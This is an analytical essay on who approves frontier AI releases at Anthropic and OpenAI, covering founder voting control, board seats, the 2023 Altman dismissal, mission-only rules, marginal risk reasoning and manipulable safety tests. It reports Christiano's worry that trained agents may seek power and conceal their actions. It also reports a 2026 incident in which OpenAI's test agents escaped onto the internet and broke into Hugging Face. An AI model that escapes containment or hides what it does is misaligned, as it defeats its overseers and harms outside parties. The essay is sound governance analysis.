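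The founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but they have much more voting power than that stake suggests. Anthropic warned investors that issuing more shares will not reduce the voting power of the trust and the founders, UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reported. Public shareholders can vote, but on general matters they will lose whenever the founders vote against them. A columnist in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) went further, concluding that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run.

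Outside investors therefore cannot remove the trust through an ordinary vote that the founders oppose. The share classes alone don't determine whether the supermajority rule survives or how large a majority it now requires. If it survives and the founders' votes count towards it, investors could use it only with the founders' support. The founders, with just over half the votes, would need support from some of the other shareholders. The trust would then be at greater risk from the executives it exists to check than from investors.

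No founder controls this block alone. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share, so Amodei needs three of the other six to agree. Founders can lose their place by leaving Anthropic or selling too many shares. The limit on selling keeps the voting power with people committed to the company, but it also makes a founder's vote depend on keeping a financial stake.

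### The seventh seat on Anthropic's board

The trust can't dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; it can only elect directors who might do so. The Straits Times and The Tech Portal report that it elects four of the seven directors.

One of those four seats may come with a condition. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust fills three seats directly and nominates a seventh director, whom it can neither appoint nor remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' reporting with the help of AI, so its account is weaker evidence than the prospectus would be. If it is accurate, the board looks like this:

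| Seats | Who fills them | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| One | The trust nominates | The nominating committee |
| Three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei | Class A and Class F shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% | Nobody |

HeadTopics also expects the founders to control the nominating committee. A Reuters report in The Standard confirms only that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, so a founder can join the committee even though it can limit the trust's power over the board.

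If the three directors whom the trust elects directly want to stop a release and the three whom the shareholders elect want to go ahead, the seventh director decides. Neither side can replace that director alone. If they can't agree on who should fill the seat, it may stay empty and the vote could be tied at three each. The release would then normally go ahead, because the executives can carry out their plans unless the board acts.

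If a Risk Report needs the board's approval because it relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, a tied vote would hold it back. The trust could also refuse the report even if the directors approved it.

### OpenAI's committee and its own board

Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sit on the board they report to. They can argue their case there directly, but the board isn't a separate check on them. At the time of the restructuring, the board also included Altman. A member who wants to stop a release may therefore have to persuade fellow board members, most of whom are also directors of the company.

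Fried told Gioino that Altman selected the current board. That can't be true of Adam D'Angelo, who joined in 2018, the year before Altman became chief executive, and voted to dismiss him in 2023. D'Angelo later joined the SSC. Fried's broader concern is that good arrangements have to work for decades, including after the current directors have left.

The appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026 also suggests that the board does not pick only people it is comfortable with. Christiano researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and was among the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT. When he joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, he published his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

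He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of permanently losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these numbers rough expressions of his beliefs. He worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than researchers learn to make it safe. He also worried that training rewards agents for success in ways that could lead them to seek power and hide what they are doing.

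Christiano added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify from outside. His statement makes his own conduct a little easier to judge, because people can ask him why he didn't object if OpenAI releases a model that seems dangerous by the standards he set out. But having taken a public position, he could also oppose a safe release just to appear consistent.

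### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's non-profit board voted to dismiss Altman. Three of them, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for the company. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist. The four said Altman had not been consistently candid with the board.

On paper, OpenAI's board controlled the company and, as Time noted, had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. But Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. According to Gioino, nearly all of the 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever, who was a member of the board, also signed the letter.

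The staff had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees were also loyal to him or angry that the board had explained so little. Nobody can tell how many would have signed without a sale pending.

Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Fried considers the episode a defeat for safety as the directors understood it, because their attempt to remove Altman failed and several safety researchers later left the company.

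The outside directors passed the usual tests of independence. Altman did not employ them and could not remove them, and they acted against him. Their decision failed because the company could not operate without its staff. A director can therefore be free of ties to the chief executive and still depend on people who support him.

The case is less informative about releases. Staff would probably resist less if one model were held back for a few weeks, because that doesn't threaten everyone's job and savings the way dismissing a popular chief executive does. A long pause would be more like the events of 2023, especially if competitors were hiring.

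At the time, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Israel whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not. Anthropic's board answers partly to shareholders, which makes a sudden break with them less likely. But employees could still make the same threat to resign if directors dismissed Amodei. No class of shares can prevent that, and many employees now own stock that trades every day.

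### Family, friends and former colleagues

The closest personal tie is between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board that oversees him and also works under him as president. Delaware's definition of a disinterested director would make it hard to treat her as independent on a matter in which her brother had a personal interest, although a release would not usually be such a matter.

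The seven founders have known each other for years, some for more than a decade, and all worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic. According to The Straits Times, they have stayed united since. Long acquaintance may help them disagree frankly in private, but it also makes voting publicly against the others harder. Their votes inside Founder LLC help decide who sits on the board.

Shared beliefs can affect an approver's judgment as much as friendship can. HeadTopics cites Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, on Silicon Valley's echo chambers, where leaders sincerely believe that their work benefits humanity. She suggested that someone immersed in that environment might not ask the right questions about public benefit. A director who thinks this way has no private motive to remove and decides on the merits, but may never consider the strongest reasons to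 refuse approval.

Strict rules against professional ties would also exclude many of the people best able to judge a model. Anthropic's trust lost two of its most knowledgeable members because of their other jobs in the same field. Jason Matheny, who runs the research institute RAND, left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano, who has worked with both leading developers, left a few months later, in 2024, to lead work on AI safety for the US government.

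### What studies of other companies found

Researchers have studied these questions at ordinary companies, where there are more boards to compare. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) examined the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. Management presented a single option on 99% of issues, and directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed.

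The directors were still quite active. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive. Most of this activity would not appear in a record of the votes alone.

The same may be true of AI companies. If a board disagreed with its chief executive on 2.5% of matters, and each decision was separate, it would have about a 60% chance of agreeing 20 times in a row. But the companies studied were partly state-owned, and most of their decisions were routine. Directors of an AI company might disagree more often about a dangerous model, or less often if they didn't understand it.

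Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, looked at whether directors who join after the chief executive are weaker monitors. At large US companies from 1996 to 2010, they measured the share of each board's directors who had joined during the current chief executive's tenure. As that share rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and their pay increased. Directors who counted as independent under the usual rules but had joined after the chief executive behaved as though they were not independent.

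Those results come from comparisons between companies, so other traits of companies with long-serving chief executives could explain part of the pattern. The measure is also poorly suited to a company whose founder still runs it. Amodei has led Anthropic from the beginning, so every other director started with him or came later. The pattern probably arises because chief executives influence who joins their boards. The trust exists to weaken that influence, so the finding applies more directly to seats the founders fill than to those the trust fills.

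Bank risk managers are a closer comparison for the staff who assess models. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 large US bank holding companies. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better share performance during it.

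Cautious banks may have been more willing to hire strong risk officers, in which case the officers deserve only part of the credit. Banks also learn from frequent losses on loans, while AI developers have little experience of the catastrophes they most want to prevent. Still, the risk officers who seemed to help were well-paid insiders, which is some reason to care about the rank of an RSO or a safety adviser as well as their independence.

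### The case for approvers who have a stake

Some people doubt that outsiders make better approvers. A person with no stake in a company may know little about its products, have little time to study them and lose nothing from a wrong decision. Companies pay directors in shares partly to give them a reason to care.

Anthropic's arrangements are open to this criticism. At the time of the prospectus, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research. Shah and Fontaine also run organisations of their own. Executives who work on the models every day could probably find the weak points in a safety argument much faster than any of these four.

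But outside experience can be valuable. The head of a drug company knows what it is like to hold back a profitable product until the tests are finished, and a former central banker has had to act on uncertain evidence about rare disasters. Trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some for reasons such as customer confidentiality. Their reputations would also suffer if they ignored a serious danger.

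The opposing case is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether a safeguard works. Knowledge matters most on these questions, and an approver's stake in the company may do limited harm if others can check the answer. The case is weaker on whether a known risk is worth taking, because an executive with billions of dollars in shares has no special expertise in how much danger the public should accept and has a large financial reason to accept more.

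## Which benefits and costs are approvers meant to weigh?

A motive is unrelated to a release only if the approver is not supposed to consider it, and the rules on what to consider differ between companies. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, a public benefit and the interests of the people affected. OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general allow its directors to consider only the company's mission when deciding safety questions. Under Anthropic's policy, approvers consider whether the benefits to the world justify catastrophic risks.

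These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose again that releasing a model today would benefit users by $35 million and the company by $25 million, with a 1% chance that criminals use it for an attack costing $4 billion. The expected harm is $40 million.

| Standard | Counts in favour | Counts against | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit balanced with public purpose | $60 million | $40 million | Release |
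| Mission only | $35 million | $40 million | Hold |
| Benefit to the world against catastrophic risk | At least $35 million | Possibly nothing | Release |

The last row looks strange because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A $4 billion attack would probably not qualify, so Anthropic would have to handle it under its other policies.

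The table also makes the Delaware rule look more exact than it is. The statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest, so directors could also lawfully hold this model back for the public's sake.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 could go ahead only if two attorneys general did not object. In the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, OpenAI agreed that the company's certificate of incorporation would require its board to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware News announced the same rule a day later.

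The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development and distribution. Directors can therefore weigh a model's benefits to patients or scientists, and they don't have to choose the least risky option.

How directors should weigh income is less clear. Shareholders' gains don't count, but a director could argue that the company's $25 million would pay for safety research and so serve the mission. That argument is reasonable if the research would otherwise not happen. If directors accept it for any profit, they are again balancing profit against purpose. The California memorandum doesn't address this question.

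The rule also covers only "safety and security issues". The memorandum applies it to what members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do and decide in their committee roles, so it clearly covers a release that the committee takes up. But a launch date is both a safety and a commercial matter. If the board treats it as purely commercial, the ordinary duty to balance interests applies, and the board must again weigh shareholders' financial interests.

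Both attorneys general wrote the rule for directors. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement extends it to the chief executive when he approves a release under the *Preparedness Framework*. He could therefore weigh income that the board would have to ignore if it reviewed his decision.

The memorandum gives the SSC a stronger position than OpenAI's published procedures suggest. It requires a contract between the company and the non-profit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with practice before the restructuring. This might mean that the committee must consent to each major release, or only that it can veto one. The contract should settle this, but OpenAI only has to give it to the California attorney general, not publish it.

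Under both agreements, the SSC can also require safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its members can therefore decide that releasing a model that passed the safety framework's tests would not serve the mission.

Public officials have more power to enforce these terms than the public has under ordinary public benefit law. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a non-profit, in this case all of humanity. Disputes over the California memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. But officials would struggle to prove that a director was considering the share price if that director spoke only of the mission.

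Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Zico Kolter later testified that the SSC had twice asked for a model to be delayed. This counts against Weissman's claim, though it doesn't show how the committee weighed the benefits.

### Benefit to the world against catastrophic risk

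Every Anthropic Risk Report must contain a "risk-benefit determination", the company's judgment of whether benefits justify risks. Anthropic's policy refers to benefits to the world and does not list income among them. It sets no minimum ratio of benefit to risk for a model.

Anthropic's directors are also subject to the Delaware statute, which requires them to take shareholders' interests into account. A director voting on a Risk Report might therefore have two standards in mind. One way to reconcile them, which Anthropic does not spell out, is to treat the policy as a minimum, so that directors may consider what shareholders would gain only after the report shows that the world gains.

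Anthropic can also change the definitions on the risk side. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help such people but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold.

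Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the danger it is worried about. The change also matters less than it would if reaching the threshold blocked a release, because Anthropic must assess the remaining risk of each threat either way. Still, readers comparing successive reports may mistake a change in the definition for a change in the models.

### How marginal risk analysis works

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every AI developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If criminals can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, the absolute risk may be high while the marginal risk is low.

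Marginal risk matters to Anthropic because of a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer pauses until it has better safeguards and the others continue, the dangerous models still arrive, and the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast development proceeds. The developer that paused falls behind and loses much of its ability to do safety research or influence policy, so its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

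Relying on the argument can require votes by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and it also brings duties of disclosure. The disclosure duties apply if Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
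- any benefits of keeping its current models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic rated the risks it examined as low in both February and August, so these duties would not have applied. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. This promise is useful because a developer could otherwise write "low risk" when it meant "no worse than everyone else".

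### Two companies that each approve

The usual objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose two companies, North and South, have built similar models, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Having one model on the market creates a 3% chance of that catastrophe. A second adds only one percentage point, because criminals who already have one model gain little from another. The first model is worth $20 billion to the world, and the second adds $15 billion.

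| Models released | Benefit | Expected harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | $20 billion | $30 billion | −$10 billion |
| Both | $35 billion | $40 billion | −$5 billion |

North would refuse to release its model if it expected South not to release its own. But if North assumes South will release, its own model adds $15 billion of benefit and only $10 billion of harm, so it approves. South reasons the same way about North. Both companies release their models, and the world is $5 billion worse off than if both had refused.

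North's reasoning is correct if South will release, since in this example two models do less damage than one. Approving improves the outcome by $5 billion if South releases and worsens it by $10 billion if South doesn't, so North should approve only if it thinks the chance of South releasing is more than two in three.

That calculation assumes that South ignores what North does. Suppose instead that South will certainly release if North does, but may wait if North waits. Releasing then makes a loss of $5 billion certain, while waiting risks a loss of $10 billion. North should wait if it thinks South is less than 50% likely to release alone.

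According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that it affects other developers, who train on its models' outputs, use Claude in their own work, pick up its research and invest more when they see what is possible. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, but some of those risks may exist sooner because of Anthropic.

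Commercial interests can start the process. If North also counted $12 billion of income to itself, releasing alone would appear to be worth $2 billion. An ordinary public benefit corporation is allowed to count that income. South could then cite North's model as a reason to release its own, even if South considered only the public good.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Two companies that would both prefer to wait can solve this problem by each promising to wait if the other does. Anthropic has made limited promises of this kind for models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the competitor has contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it can do so. It will also delay if it has a clear lead and cannot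 make such an argument about its own models.

These promises do not cover the situation in the example, where two companies are level and neither has good enough safeguards. Anthropic would not be in the lead, and its competitor would not be setting a standard to match. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's earlier policies left less room to consider marginal risk. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Both versions started from strict requirements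 that Anthropic could lower, whereas it now starts from weaker requirements and adopts stronger ones if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund at first criticized the new policy but came to prefer it on balance. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause along with the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. It also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered expensive requirements. They think it is better to state openly that risk is high than to make a commitment the company would not keep.

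Williams and Freund also point out that the change gives up a strong public signal. A pause by a leading developer would have signalled that the danger was serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report in which the developer calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would attract much less attention. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

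### OpenAI's clause on competitors' releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a narrower version of this idea. Anthropic can consider the risks that other AI systems pose in general, whereas OpenAI may relax its requirements only after another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Even then, relaxing them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer.

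North could not use this clause to justify going first, because a forecast that South will release is not enough. If South has already released, North would, under Anthropic's approach, weigh $15 billion of extra benefit against $10 billion of extra harm and go ahead. In the same situation under OpenAI's clause, North would consider only whether raising the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 4% is a meaningful increase. Most people would probably say it is, since the risk rises by a third, and North would then have to keep its stricter safeguards however large the benefits were.

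The promise to stay more protective than the other developer can require little. If a careless competitor's safeguards stop 10% of attempts at misuse, a company that stops 11% keeps the promise. Any stronger protection therefore has to come mostly from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI does not put a number on "meaningfully".

OpenAI's mission-only rule allows this reasoning if a director sincerely concludes that humanity is better off with a more careful company at the frontier. The rule does not allow a director to use the argument to protect OpenAI's market share. Either motive would produce the same vote, so outsiders could not tell from the vote which one the director had.

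### When someone else has already cleared the model

Governments, outside evaluators and business partners sometimes test a model before its release. Approvers should take the results seriously, especially when the testers are better than the company at finding problems. Mowshowitz concluded from the August report that the British government's AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around the company's safeguards.

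Approvers can't tell how much a clearance should reassure them unless they know how often the tester clears flawed models. Suppose directors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and a government laboratory then clears it. If the laboratory clears 95% of sound models but also 60% of flawed ones, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 14%. If it clears 10% of flawed ones instead, the chance falls below 3%.

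Even a perfect test would leave part of the decision to the company. A government laboratory might establish that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, but not examine fraud or whether waiting a month would be better. A business partner might check only whether the model is safe for its own customers. An approver can accept their findings and still make the organisation's own judgment by weighing the remaining risks against the benefits. If she approves because the model "has been cleared", she is relying on tests that didn't cover whether the benefits justify those risks.

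A laboratory's clearance can also tempt an approver to say yes, whatever it shows about the model, because it gives her someone to share the blame with. To apply the removal test here, she should ask whether she would still approve if the findings were the same but nobody would ever learn that the laboratory had tested the model.

A company's board and a government can also defer to each other. If the government clears a model because it trusts the company's assessment, and the board approves it because the government did, the public sees two approvals that both rest on the company's assessment. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by asking its external reviewers to criticise its evidence and reasoning rather than approve a release. But The Next Web and Mowshowitz both noted that the LTBT hadn't requested an external review of the August report.

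### Can outsiders check the benefits?

In February, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test". In its summary, it said that continuing kept the company able to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities", including especially useful applications of AI, showing that safer practices are workable, and informing the world about the technology. The benefit therefore comes mostly from having Anthropic at the frontier, and much less from what any one model does for its users.

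In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The investor news feed Webull reported that the company still found that the benefits outweighed the risks but accepted that this could change as its systems became more capable.

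Mowshowitz lists the benefits that Anthropic claimed, including its handling of the Mythos Preview model (which it held back from wide release for an extended period), its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for safety laws such as California's SB 53, its alignment research, and its publication of information about risks. Outsiders can confirm that most of these happened, but the list doesn't show how much good each one did or whether it required Anthropic to keep building more powerful models.

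Several of the items are benefits only by comparison with a less careful company. Holding back a dangerous model helps the world if someone else would have released it, but that is hardly a reason to have built the model. Mowshowitz summed up this part of the case as "You should see the other guy." The argument closely resembles marginal risk analysis, except that competitors' behaviour makes the benefits look larger rather than the risks smaller. Anthropic can make this argument without triggering its extra disclosure duties, because those duties depend on how it argues about risk.

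The risks are described more specifically, though the estimates are still very uncertain. For novel biological weapons, the August report estimates the chances that a given group tries to develop one, that it succeeds and that someone then uses the weapon. By Mowshowitz's account, the resulting estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If such an attack did $100 trillion of damage, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected cost would be between $500 million and $200 billion a year. Anthropic's models would account for only part of that. But a benefit that easily outweighs the lower figure might be far smaller than the higher one, so the size of the benefits matters.

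Specific claims are also easier for outsiders to dispute. Mowshowitz thought several of the estimates for biological weapons were too low and explained why. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that one of the February report's findings rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Nobody can examine the claim about benefits in the same way, because Anthropic has given no estimate or survey to support it.

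Some vagueness is reasonable, because the value of better laws or a safer industry is hard to measure, and invented numbers could mislead people more than an honest list does. Williams and Freund wrote in March that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic could be objective about its own work, but saw merit in several of the claims and praised the company for publishing them.

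Anthropic could still make the determination easier to check without quantifying every benefit and cost. For a particular model, it could name the main benefits, estimate what the world would lose if the release were delayed three months, and state how high the risk would have to be to outweigh the benefits. The policy already calls for an assessment of each model the report covers, although Anthropic may group similar models. If the company had stated in February what level of misalignment risk would outweigh the benefits, readers in August could have checked whether the increase to "low" had brought the risk any closer to that level.

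## Can approvers judge on evidence that management supplies?

A director with no ties to management may still rely on it for almost everything she knows about a model. As Schuett points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. The executives may pass on what they think the board wants to hear.

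Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Whoever has the information has real authority. In their model, a board and its managers each try to find out which of several projects is worth pursuing. Some projects would be disastrous, so a board that has learned nothing won't pick one at random. It accepts the managers' proposal if it thinks their interests are close enough to its own.

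Suppose managers learn enough to judge 90% of the matters that come up, and the board learns enough to judge 20%. The board decides that 20% itself. In another 72% (90% of the remaining 80%), it accepts what the managers propose. In the last 8%, neither knows enough, and nothing goes ahead. The board has formal authority in every case, but the managers have real authority in most of them.

More checking by the board doesn't always help. If managers want the same thing as the board 80% of the time, the board gets the result it wants in about 78% of cases. If directors then start investigating half of all matters themselves, managers who expect to be overruled may put in less work. If managers then learn enough to judge only 60% of matters, the board gets what it wants in 74% of cases. This argument for leaving managers alone is weaker for safety tests, because a company can require staff to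 run them even if directors are likely to disagree with the conclusions.

OpenAI's handling of a cyberattack in July 2026 illustrates the distinction. AI agents that the company was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Not For Private Gain points out that employees decided how to test an unreleased model, how to supervise it, and how soon to resume testing. The non-profit had formal control over these kinds of decisions.

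Managers may not have the information either. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI developer has identified. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If that account is right, even managers who shared everything they knew could not have warned the board during the attack.

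### An honest report from a lax test

Managers can also influence an unbiased board without lying or hiding anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run and must show the judge the result. Even though the judge knows how the investigation works, the prosecutor can design it to produce more convictions than a complete inquiry would.

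Suppose one AI model in five is unsafe, and a board approves a release if the chance of danger is at most 10%. Without a test, the chance is 20% and the board refuses every model. With a perfect test, it approves the 80% that are safe. Managers who want as many releases as possible could instead design a test that all safe models pass and that 44% of unsafe models also pass. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

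| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Unsafe models | 88 | 112 | 200 |
| All models | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |

Of the 888 models with a favourable report, 88 (9.9%) are unsafe, so the board approves all of them. If *x* is the share of unsafe models that pass, the chance that a passing model is unsafe is 0.2*x* ÷ (0.8 + 0.2*x*). That chance reaches 10% when *x* is about 44.4%, so the managers can't make the test much more lenient without losing the board's approval.

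The board understands all this and still approves, because each release falls just within its 10% limit on risk. That limit implies that the board considers one unsafe release nine times as bad as a safe release is good. If a safe release counts as +1 and an unsafe one as −9, approving all 888 models (800 safe and 88 unsafe) is worth 800 − 792, or 8, so the board gains almost nothing from its right to refuse. A perfect test would have been worth 800.

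The example assumes that managers choose the design before seeing any results and report every result truthfully. It also assumes that the board knows the design, agrees that one model in five is unsafe, and has no other evidence.

Without these assumptions, the board can do worse. Suppose managers secretly retest each failed model once, and an unsafe model again has a 44% chance of passing. About 69% of unsafe models would then pass, and nearly 15% of favourable reports would be about unsafe models. The board would refuse approval if it knew about the retests. OpenAI requires staff to decide before testing which results would suggest danger. This makes a bad result harder to explain away, but it doesn't stop staff from choosing a lenient test.

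An outside test helps less if managers can adjust their own test to it. Suppose an evaluator catches half of the unsafe models that the managers pass. Only 44 unsafe models would get through instead of 88, and the value to the board would rise from 8 to 404. But the managers could loosen their test until 88% of unsafe models, or 176, passed it. The evaluator would catch half of them, leaving 88 again. Managers would find it harder to adjust in this way if the evaluator chose what to examine after the company had settled its own methods.

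A board can also protect itself by setting a stricter limit in advance. If it would approve only models with at most a 1% chance of being unsafe, managers could get approval for only about 4% of unsafe models, and the value to the board would rise to 728. The limit is hard to keep, because the board would gain, by its own reckoning, from approving a finished model with a 5% chance of being unsafe. This is an argument for fixed, published limits, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently moved away from them towards overall judgments.

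A test can be this lax unintentionally, because evaluators don't know how to find every dangerous capability. The board's evidence is then just as weak, though staff who want a better test would fix the gaps they discover.

### What OpenAI's directors heard before November 2023

Two of the best-known disputes between Sam Altman and the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 are about how much he told them about releases.

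Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on *The TED AI Show* podcast in 2024 that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, answered in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project. ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months.

Their answer is reasonable if the board only needed to judge the dangers of new models. But turning an existing model into a free chat service let far more people use it, and the directors could weigh the effects only if they heard about the plan beforehand.

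The other dispute involves the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body in which representatives of OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed the companies' most capable models before release. It was not a board of directors.

Keach Hagey described two incidents in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025). In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors were considering three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. By Hagey's account, Altman did not mention the test during a six-hour board meeting, and directors learned of it afterward when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

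Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition shown at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive and former general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

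Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that his dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which does not cover what Altman told directors about particular approvals.

Schuett advised caution about early reports of the dispute because many details were not yet public. Murati's sworn testimony is stronger evidence than anonymous press accounts, but it concerns what Altman told her, not what he told the directors. It therefore makes Hagey's account of the three enhancements more plausible without confirming it.

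Altman may also have made honest mistakes, since the head of a fast-growing company could misremember which of several features a committee had cleared. The directors' position would have been just as weak, because they would have voted believing that another body had already checked all three features. In Hagey's account, Toner found the error by asking for the record of approval. A company could avoid the problem with little effort by having the safety committee send its decisions straight to the directors.

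### An auditor who reports to the board

Many large companies give their boards a separate source of information through an internal audit team. The team works for the company but is organisationally independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Schuett explains internal audit's role with the Three Lines Model, which is widely used in finance. The first line is the teams that build and sell products and are mainly responsible for managing their risks. The second line is specialists who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model poses little danger, and the head of internal audit might add that the method behind that estimate is flawed.

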